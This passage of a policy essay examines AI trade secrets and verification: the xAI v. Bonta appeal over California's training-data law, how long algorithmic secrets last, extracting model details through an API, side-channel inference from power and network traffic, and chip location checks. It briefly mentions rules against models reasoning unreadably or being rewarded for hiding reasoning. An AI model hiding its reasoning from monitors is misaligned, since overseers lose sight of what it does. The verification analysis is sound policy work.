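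The vagueness claim failed for lack of evidence. Bernal observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that a list of topics can give fair notice without being complete. He left open whether the law covers only data used to train a model or everything used in developing it. A developer's failed experiments could be covered under the second reading but not the first.

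According to PPC Land, Bernal's order treated AB 2013 as a duty to inform the public directly, not to report to the government, and under Ninth Circuit precedent a duty to inform the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A verification rule that sent the same facts only to a regulator might therefore be easier to defend, though the social media law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024 also required reports to the state.

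### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on 15 July that facts which help consumers compare AI models are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. It also argued that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI. xAI replied in September.

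Several outside groups filed briefs for California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of any law that requires accurate information about a commercial product. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data. They also argued that undisclosed data can contain personal information or overlap with the tests used to grade the model. Their argument supports disclosure to someone, but a confidential inspector could check for that overlap at least as well as the public could.

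At the hearing on 18 November, the three judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judge Danielle Forrest also put a hard question to California's lawyer, asking where the state's power to demand information ends. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings, and Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the proceedings in his own court.

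The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but its reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling that strict scrutiny applies would endanger other AI transparency laws in California, Illinois and New York. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten those laws less.

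### Questions to ask about any secrecy claim

When a company claims that disclosure would destroy a trade secret, regulators and legislators can assess the claim without waiting for a court. The weaknesses in xAI's case suggest five questions to ask any such company.

1. What exactly is the secret? "Our training data" is too broad to assess. The name of a supplier, the number of tokens bought from it and the rule for discarding bad pages are separate items, and a company may have a good claim to one and not the others. If the company can't be specific in public, it can be specific in a sealed filing.

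2. Do rivals already know it? They may have read it in court papers, learned it from former employees or worked it out from published figures. A company should also explain what a rival would do differently with the information. Confirming what everyone in the industry assumes does little harm.

3. Have comparable companies disclosed it, and did they suffer for it? CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted statements. But those statements are too broad to show what naming individual sources would do, and IBM, which does name its licensed sources, has less to lose than a frontier developer.

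4. How long will it stay valuable? xAI complains that AB 2013 covers models that consumers no longer use regularly. That may make the disclosures less useful to consumers, but it also suggests that some of the secrets are worth less to competitors. They may still be valuable if the developer uses the same data in its newer models. A company can say when it would accept publication, and if its answer is never, it should explain why.

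5. Would a less precise figure serve the purpose? Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a model with 500 billion weights used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. If the developer says that it processed between 10 and 20 trillion tokens, the standard approximation gives 3 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comfortably below the limit. For a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would need a more exact number.

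### A strong claim and a weak one

xAI's claim about the size of its datasets is weak, at least for the total. The item is specific enough, but xAI argues that rivals who knew the size could tell what data they lacked, and a total doesn't reveal that. Ten trillion tokens of web pages and ten trillion tokens of court filings produce the same number. Other developers have published such totals, including DeepSeek, which reported 14.8 trillion tokens for the model it released in December 2024. The total would still help a rival estimate training compute, but AB 2013 accepts general ranges, which make that estimate much rougher.

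The claim would be much stronger for a valuable source that nobody else had found. Suppose xAI had licensed a private collection of legal briefs, and showed in a sealed filing that no competitor used it and that it made Grok better at answering legal questions. The secret would be the name of the collection's owner. Few developers name their licensed sources, and the name could outlast any one model in value, until a rival found the collection or something as good. A customer choosing a legal assistant would learn nearly as much from the phrase "licensed legal documents" as from the owner's name.

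Publishing the name would therefore be hard to justify as consumer information. California might not insist on it, since the state says it wants only high-level descriptions, but the law calls for the "sources or owners" of datasets and has no procedure for marking an answer as confidential. A separate California law, SB 53, covers safety disclosures by the largest AI developers and lets them redact trade secrets from what they publish. The legal research group LawAI describes this as a safety valve that can also reduce the risk of takings claims.

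Even this strong claim would not justify hiding the name from everyone. A regulator checking the licence could read the contract without publishing it. To show that AI training data is secret, xAI cites court orders that protect it during lawsuits. Those orders also show that courts can let an opponent's lawyers and experts examine such material under restrictions.

### The companies' best reply

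Companies can fairly object that these questions demand evidence they cannot have. To prove harm in advance, a developer has to predict how competitors would use information they have never seen, and the best evidence would be in the competitors' own plans. Proof that emerges after disclosure comes too late, because a court cannot make competitors forget what they have learned. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a case xAI cites, a federal court in California accepted that disclosing trade secrets can cause irreparable harm.

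xAI also cites Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down Massachusetts rules that could have made cigarette brands' ingredient lists public. The lead opinion said that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable trade secrets. On that view, the state should have to prove the benefit before the company has to prove the harm.

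A rival might also combine several facts that are harmless on their own. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources of their datasets and the number of data points, and a strict regulator might interpret this as requiring a number for each dataset. Suppose a developer listed 8 trillion tokens of web pages, 1.5 trillion of computer code and 0.5 trillion of scientific papers. A rival could then calculate a mixture of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, although AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the mixture. The result would be approximate, because developers often use some data several times and leave some out, but it could still save the rival some experiments. Trade secret law recognises this kind of secret, and one decision that xAI cites holds that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

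Both objections are sound, but neither can settle a claim alone. Every disclosure is irreversible, even of facts no rival wants, so regulators who accepted irreversibility as sufficient grounds for secrecy would have to block all disclosure. Irreversibility is a better reason to start cautiously. A regulator can publish a range now and the exact figure later if the range proves inadequate, but it can't take back an exact figure. It can also receive the details in confidence and decide whether to publish them after hearing the company's objections. The drawback of caution is that customers and copyright holders go without the information in the meantime.

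A company that fears a rival will combine disclosed facts can show which facts the rival would use and what it would learn from them, as in the example of the three datasets. The regulator can then often prevent the rival from working this out by changing a single item, in this case by asking for one total instead of three.

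## Working out what architecture and training methods give away

Besides copying a developer's training data, a rival would want to learn how the developer designed and trained its model. An algorithmic secret is any piece of that knowledge that competitors don't have.

Some of these secrets concern the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has, how wide they are, and whether it uses all its weights or only some for each piece of text. Others concern the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Its settings include the size of each adjustment and how that size changes during the run, and a bad choice can ruin a run that costs millions of dollars. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and software rewards its better attempts, a developer may also keep secret how it chooses the tasks, scores the attempts and decides when to stop.

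The results of failed experiments are also sensitive, because a rival that knows what didn't work can avoid paying to find out. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state trade secret laws, covers lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work, according to its official commentary.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte, and a company can restrict who copies a file that size and watch for it leaving the network. The most valuable fact about how the company trained the model might fit in a sentence that an engineer could repeat in conversation. A court can order a thief to delete stolen weights, and the stolen model will eventually fall behind newer ones, but a rival that learns a method can't be made to forget it and can use it in every model it trains from then on.

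A thief can use stolen weights almost at once, while a training method is useful only to an organisation with skilled staff and a lot of chips. A security agency worried about terrorists should therefore worry more about weights. An agency worried about a rival state has reason to care about both, since a method that halves the compute needed helps a state short of chips as much as doubling its supply would.

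A criminal case suggests that conversations may already be a target. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a company conference room. Prosecutors told the court that staff used the room to discuss sensitive research and proprietary technology, among other things (National Herald, *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Associated Press, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*). Prosecutors have not proved the allegations, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.

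### Estimating how long a secret lasts

Suppose a method lets its owner train the same model with 1/k of the compute. If k is 2, a rival that would otherwise spend $200 million on a training run would save $100 million by learning the method.

The secret's value can also be measured in time. Rivals make discoveries of their own, and if the field as a whole becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t months a rival's training is g^(t/12) times more efficient than it was. The rival reaches the efficiency that the secret gave its owner when this equals k, which gives

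t = 12 × ln k / ln g

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, which rounds to 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimated g at about 6. The table shows how long rivals would take to catch up unaided at each rate.

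| Efficiency gain from the secret (k) | Catch-up time if g = 3 | Catch-up time if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 5 | 17.6 months | 10.8 months |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 15.4 months |

The figure of 6 is very uncertain. The 2025 study relied on three families of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, and these gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20. Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50. At 50, rivals would match a doubling of efficiency in about two months, and at 1 they would never match it. The central estimate rose to about 9 when the researchers looked instead at the most efficiently trained models of each period.

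The formula also assumes that progress is smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. A rival might match a small adjustment within weeks but wait years for another change as large as the Transformer. The gains were also much smaller for models trained with little compute, so a secret that is very valuable to a frontier developer may be of little use to a start-up.

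Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and Google's subsidiary DeepMind published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022. Anyone could use both methods, which is partly why the field improved so quickly. If developers now keep their best methods to themselves, each will improve more slowly than the historical figures imply, and secrets will last longer.

A rival that catches up in this sense will probably still be behind, because the owner will probably have improved by the time the rival reaches its old efficiency. If the secret works alongside everything else the field discovers, its owner could stay k times ahead until someone finds the same method or an equivalent. But disclosure may not save a rival the whole catch-up time, because its engineers would still have to make the method work on their own systems.

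Some secrets have no obvious k. A reinforcement learning recipe, for example, may give a model an ability it would otherwise lack, rather than produce the same model with less compute. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves such recipes out. Several small secrets can also add up to a large one. If their effects are independent, three methods with a k of 1.3 each have a combined k of about 2.2.

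The formula has so many gaps that it is better for testing claims than for predicting dates. At either rate, rivals would match a 20 per cent improvement within two months, so a company that wants to keep such an improvement secret for five years should explain why it is so hard to match.

### What customers can work out

A company's own product may reveal what the company is trying to keep secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that paying customers could recover part of a commercial model's design through its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends it requests. They recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, apart from some unavoidable mathematical ambiguity, and confirmed that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 units wide. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo,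 a more capable model, for under $200, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the technique harder or more expensive. A later paper, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), examines what customers might infer about the layers beneath the last one.

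A model's width is a clue to its total size, but the final layer is a small part of the whole, and the technique didn't reveal how OpenAI had trained the models. A regulator could therefore be fairly sceptical of a claim that width is a valuable secret, and should take a claim about an optimiser or a reward scheme more seriously. Carlini and colleagues also mention a safety reason for withholding architecture, which is that knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. That reason applies much more to publication than to a confidential report.

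### Engineers who change employers

Staff who leave take their knowledge of a company's methods with them. California, where many of the leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies rely on trade secret law instead. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) reports that lawyers think trade secret lawsuits have become more common because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protections are weak.

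Eight engineers and executives left xAI in the summer of 2025, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*. xAI sued OpenAI that September, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. xAI amended its complaint, but Lin dismissed it permanently in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

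Lin did not rule that the employees had taken nothing. xAI has separately sued one former engineer, who also faced a criminal investigation. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, suggested that if the FBI proved a theft, the question would become what OpenAI knew about it and when. But it is difficult to prove that a rival used a method when someone brought it there from memory.

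Courts have more evidence to examine when someone takes objects or documents. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 in a dispute over consumer devices, not training methods. It alleges that OpenAI employees used a stolen Apple laptop and that OpenAI asked job candidates to bring parts to interviews, according to Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In October, after the judge signalled that he was likely to act against it, the company agreed not to use the disputed secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that OpenAI countersued in November, accusing Apple of learning its plans by rehiring a former employee, and said that 400 people had left Apple to join OpenAI.

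These moves show how exposed the secrets already are. If eight people who know a method can join a competitor, sending the same method to a regulator in confidence may not add much risk. It could add more if one file combines what no single employee knows. Suarez and Haie (2025), who advise companies, note in *How to Keep Trade Secrets Secret When Regulators Expect AI Transparency* that the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act covers an AI system's general logic and its training methods. They worry that such material could leak from a government office through hackers, careless staff or weak safeguards, though they cite no case where this has happened.

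### What open-weight developers give away

Anyone who releases a model's weights also releases its architecture, because nobody can run the model without knowing how its layers connect. The open releases that Mozilla examined therefore exposed their designs, if not their training data. When OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, it described their layers in some detail but only outlined how it had trained them, which suggests that it valued its training methods more than their architecture.

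Some developers also publish their training methods. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, released in January 2025, explained the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason and discussed approaches that had failed. A month later Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported that an optimiser called Muon needed only about half the compute of the usual one, a k of about 2, and described how to use it for large models.

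Rivals used this work. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with a design similar to DeepSeek's V3, which DeepSeek had described seven months earlier. Zhipu AI used Muon to train GLM-4.5, which it released the same month. Yet publishing its methods didn't stop DeepSeek from competing, and it has since released V4.

This is good evidence that a developer can publish its methods and survive, but weaker evidence that a leading developer could do so and keep its lead. A developer that is behind has less to lose by being open, and can gain users, recruits and outside improvements. The developers thought to use the most training compute disclose the least about it, so the effect of openness on the companies with the most to lose is untested.

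### Whether a delay would be enough

One argument for stronger protection is that methods are now what mainly separates the leading companies, since all of them can buy advanced chips and crawl the same web. In the 2025 study, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the researchers' scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 units a year with no increase in training compute. In the older data, they found that more compute had contributed more than better algorithms. The two studies measure different things, so this difference may not be a real trend. But companies also publish much less than they did in 2020, so a disclosure rule would now reveal methods that rivals could once have read about in a paper.

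But leads between companies seem to be short. The ten best models in the 2025 study, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which it said performed comparably, and explained its training method.

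DeepSeek may have had help. OpenAI has accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, and rivals had learned from the launch of o1 that o1's approach worked. Companies can also be equally advanced overall but hold different secrets, so each would gain from learning the others'. Even so, ordinary improvements don't seem to stay exclusive for long, and delaying publication would protect most of their value.

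The formula also gives a rough length for the delay. Waiting T months covers any method with a k of up to g^(T/12). Six months would cover a k of up to 1.7 if g is 3 and 2.4 if g is 6, while a year would cover a k of up to 3 and 6, respectively. A drafter might set a default of one year and let a company ask for longer if it can show that no rival has found an equivalent. The drafter would also have to specify when the year begins, because if it begins when the developer first uses the method internally, much of the protection may run out before the model goes on sale.

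A verifier that has to decide whether a model may be released next month would have to see the relevant details straight away, in confidence, and only publication could be delayed. Developers can also redact an evaluator's report before others see it, as Anthropic did with one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

### Which rules need architecture at all

Many rules can be written so that verifiers need little or none of this information. For example, a limit on training compute caps the number of operations. A verifier can estimate that number from the chips, or from the number of weights and tokens, without knowing how the layers connect or how the optimiser works.

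| Rule | What the verifier has to establish | Design or methods needed |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a set number of FLOP without prior tests | The number of operations and the date of the tests | None for an estimate |
| No release of a model that scores above a set level on a risk test | The score, and that the tested model is the one released | None, if the verifier can run the model |
| No models that reason in a form people cannot read | How the model passes information from one step to the next | That part of the architecture |
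| No rewarding a model for hiding its reasoning | What the developer rewarded during training | That part of the reinforcement learning recipe |

Catching a developer that lies may require information that the rule itself doesn't mention. Baker and colleagues argue that for most rules the verifier has to identify the models, data and code a developer actually used, so that it can test them. For example, confirming an operation count by repeating part of the training requires running the training code, which contains the architecture and the optimiser settings. The developer's exposure depends on whether inspectors can read the code or only see the result. Tools that protect weights don't necessarily help. FlashProve, a system for proving which model is running, hides the weights but not the architecture.

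A simple compute limit also becomes looser as methods improve. If g is 3, a developer that stays just below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model next year that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year. Lawmakers might close that gap by counting "effective compute", which adjusts the operation count for the efficiency of the methods. But a verifier would then need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and so would need access to secrets that aren't needed for a plain operation count.

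Lawmakers could instead lower the limit every year at a fixed rate, without asking developers about their methods. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after a year to keep pace with a g of 3, or to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ with a g of 6. Since nobody knows g precisely, the limit would be too strict in some years and too loose in others, and a developer with an unusually good secret method could still train a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow.

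## Working out what chip and data centre details give away

A verifier can estimate training compute from a developer's chips without seeing the model's architecture or training methods, but details of the chips and the buildings that house them can be sensitive too. Chip makers such as Nvidia, which supplies most of the leading developers, also worry that customers may not want chips that report on them.

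The table shows what outsiders could infer from each detail a verifier might ask for. Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the developer achieves in practice.

| Detail | A rival developer could infer | Another chip buyer could infer | An attacker could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | How large a model the developer could train | How much of the supply is taken, and whether a big customer is changing supplier | Which known hardware flaws to try |
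| Location | Where the developer plans to expand | Where to expect competition for electricity | Where to send a spy or cut a cable |
| Network layout | How to make thousands of chips work together | Which networking equipment works at that scale | Which switches would stop the whole system |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips are running, and when | How much room a site has for more chips | When an outage would do the most damage |
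| Utilisation | How efficient the developer's engineering is | Whether the owner has idle chips to rent out cheaply | Little |
| Logs of what the chips run | The model's design and training method | What a cloud company's other customers are doing | Which software to attack |

Developers often announce the size of their largest clusters (groups of linked chips), so the total number of chips is rarely much of a secret. How they divide those chips between customers, experiments and training reveals more. A rival that saw half the chips move from answering customers' requests to a single training run could expect a new model within months.

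Power use is also hard to hide. Rivals can often find a site's power supply in planning documents, or estimate it from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and use it to work out roughly how many chips the site has. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site that draws 100 megawatts has roughly 70,000 chips.

A rival can learn from a developer's chip utilisation how well the developer's engineers are doing, but not how they do it. A company that uses 30 per cent of its chips' capacity and hears that a competitor uses 45 per cent learns only that it could improve. It would gain much more from the network layout, which it could copy, and most of all from the logs. Baker and colleagues consider logs made by the chips themselves to be the most transparent source a verifier could have.

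### How power and network readings can reveal a model

During training, developers usually run several copies of a model side by side on different text. After each step, the copies have to combine their adjustments to every weight, so the amount of traffic between them depends on how many weights the model has.

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and the adjustment to each weight takes up two bytes. With one common method of combining the adjustments, each copy of the model sends about twice the adjustments' total size, or 2 terabytes, at every training step. An eavesdropper who counted the bytes could work out the number of weights even if the developer encrypted the traffic, because encryption hides a message's contents but not its length.

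Power readings can show how long each step takes, because chips use less power while they wait for one another. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (2024) describes swings of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips paused or resumed together.

An eavesdropper could then combine these readings. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, working at 40 per cent of it, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second between them. If each step takes 10 seconds, the standard approximation for training compute gives

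tokens per step = (4 × 10¹⁸ × 10) ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 13 million

Over 90 days the chips would complete about 780,000 steps and process about 10 trillion tokens. The eavesdropper would then know the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of tokens per step, a setting that developers spend money to get right.

Reinforcement learning probably leaves a different pattern, because the chips alternate between generating attempts and training the model on them. The length of each phase would suggest how much compute the developer uses for it.

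In real systems, developers split models across chips in various ways, and some compress the traffic, so an eavesdropper would have to know or guess a good deal about the setup. Still, small experiments suggest that the general approach can work. In 2022 a team led from Columbia University placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a graphics chip's power cable and used the signal to work out the types, order and widths of a neural network's layers. The team had trained its software on signals from known networks, and it tested single chips, which are much easier to read than a data centre full of them.

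Such readings are less reliable for verifiers than for spies, because a developer that is breaking a rule will try to disguise them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it "likely difficult" to tell from power use what chips are doing if a well-resourced state wants to hide it. They think it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because it could then collect readings from workloads it already understood.

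A developer that breaks the rules can run pointless calculations to obscure the pattern in its power use, while a compliant developer has no reason to waste the electricity. Detailed power readings could therefore expose compliant developers' secrets and still miss violations. A verifier that asks for readings every second should explain what it will compare them with.

### The theft of Google's supercomputer designs

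One criminal case shows that at least some hardware details are valuable enough to steal. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying confidential files to a personal account in 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

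While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. One of its documents referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026)). They also said many of Google's employees and contractors could see much of the material (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026)). In January 2026 a San Francisco jury nonetheless convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

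In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He let the trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

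The sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient. Recommended sentences for theft rise with the victim's loss, so the low range suggests the court counted little financial harm to Google. The files could still be valuable, since Ding may have been caught before anyone could build anything from them.

The case is good evidence that companies have real secrets in how they design and connect AI hardware. It is much weaker evidence against the disclosures a verifier would usually want. Ding took well over a thousand pages of technical detail, and nobody could build a Google supercomputer knowing only how many chips it had and how much power they used.

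### Reporting hardware to governments

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies would also have had to report on clusters with both a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 chips of the kind in the example above) and links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

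The Bureau asked the public for comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how it should collect and store the reports. Storage mattered because a single file listing the country's largest clusters would be valuable to a foreign spy. A rival company would have had more trouble getting it, because the Defense Production Act, on which the Bureau relied, lets companies ask the government to treat their reports as confidential.

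President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Bureau never finalised the rule. That outcome is not evidence that the reports would have exposed anyone's secrets.

The European Union already collects hardware information, though to save energy rather than to check compliance with AI rules. Under its revised Energy Efficiency Directive (2023), owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must disclose their energy and water use, among other things. The Directive called for publication except where the law protects business secrets. The Commission's 2024 regulation on the reporting database then treated all figures for individual sites as commercially confidential, so the public sees only national and EU totals.

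A blanket exception is convenient for operators because nobody has to show that a particular figure would help a competitor. Local residents have reason to object, because they can't learn from a national total how much water a nearby data centre uses. Totals don't always protect operators either, since in a country with one very large data centre, a competitor could estimate its energy use from the national figure.

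National totals for data centre power use are nearly useless for checking AI training. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts. If a country's data centres draw a gigawatt, an undeclared cluster of that size would raise the total by 1.4 per cent, which nobody would notice.

### Location checks on exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers often buy the chips through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

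A location check can show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a message that proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer, because they can't speed the signal up.

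The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that these location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Scher and Thiergart see it as an advantage that the checks might reveal only a chip's general location. They also point out that the main weakness is the secret key each chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted it could answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

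In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off and accepted existing commercial security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on China nevertheless described location verification as one of the bill's requirements.

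Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. Both chambers still have to pass the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the Act is set to direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or "inventory monitoring" mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Under that wording, a company might be able to comply without location tracking, by checking its records and visiting customers. The Commerce Department's rules will determine how much the Act reveals about those customers.

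### What Nvidia objected to

Nvidia's best-known objection is about security. Its 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government scheme for encryption that officials could unlock. Researchers found serious flaws in that scheme. Nvidia's chips run in hospital scanners and air traffic systems, so an attacker who could shut them down remotely could do a lot of harm.

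That argument is convincing against a kill switch but weaker against a location check. A chip can answer a timing signal without accepting commands. NVIDIA itself supports optional monitoring software that customers know about and control. Lawmakers could meet much of the objection by banning remote shut-off in any law that requires location checks and by letting independent researchers examine the design. Some risk would remain, since any software that connects to an outside server gives attackers something to probe.

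An industry group that includes Nvidia had also argued that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible, according to Eastland. Supporters of the bill replied that existing controls were failing. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The supporters' aim, as Senator Elizabeth Warren put it, is for exported chips to be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to.

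Nvidia has since weakened the feasibility argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the intense scrutiny Nvidia faced that month over its dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates chips' locations from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers already use it to monitor more than 100,000 chips.

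This shows that location checks are practical with customers who cooperate, but not that they would catch a smuggler who tampers with the software or the chip. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese developer can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict this. Enforcing the rule requires knowing who a cloud company's customers are, and the company will want to hide that from competitors much more than it wants to hide which country its chips are in.

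### China's suspicions and the cost in sales

The Chip Security Act also caused Nvidia trouble in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. It claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this in the blog post about kill switches, published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

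The regulator published no technical evidence for its claim, and it may have had other motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But buyers can hardly check a chip with billions of transistors for hidden functions, and US politicians were openly discussing tracking at the time, so suspicion alone could lead a customer to choose another supplier.

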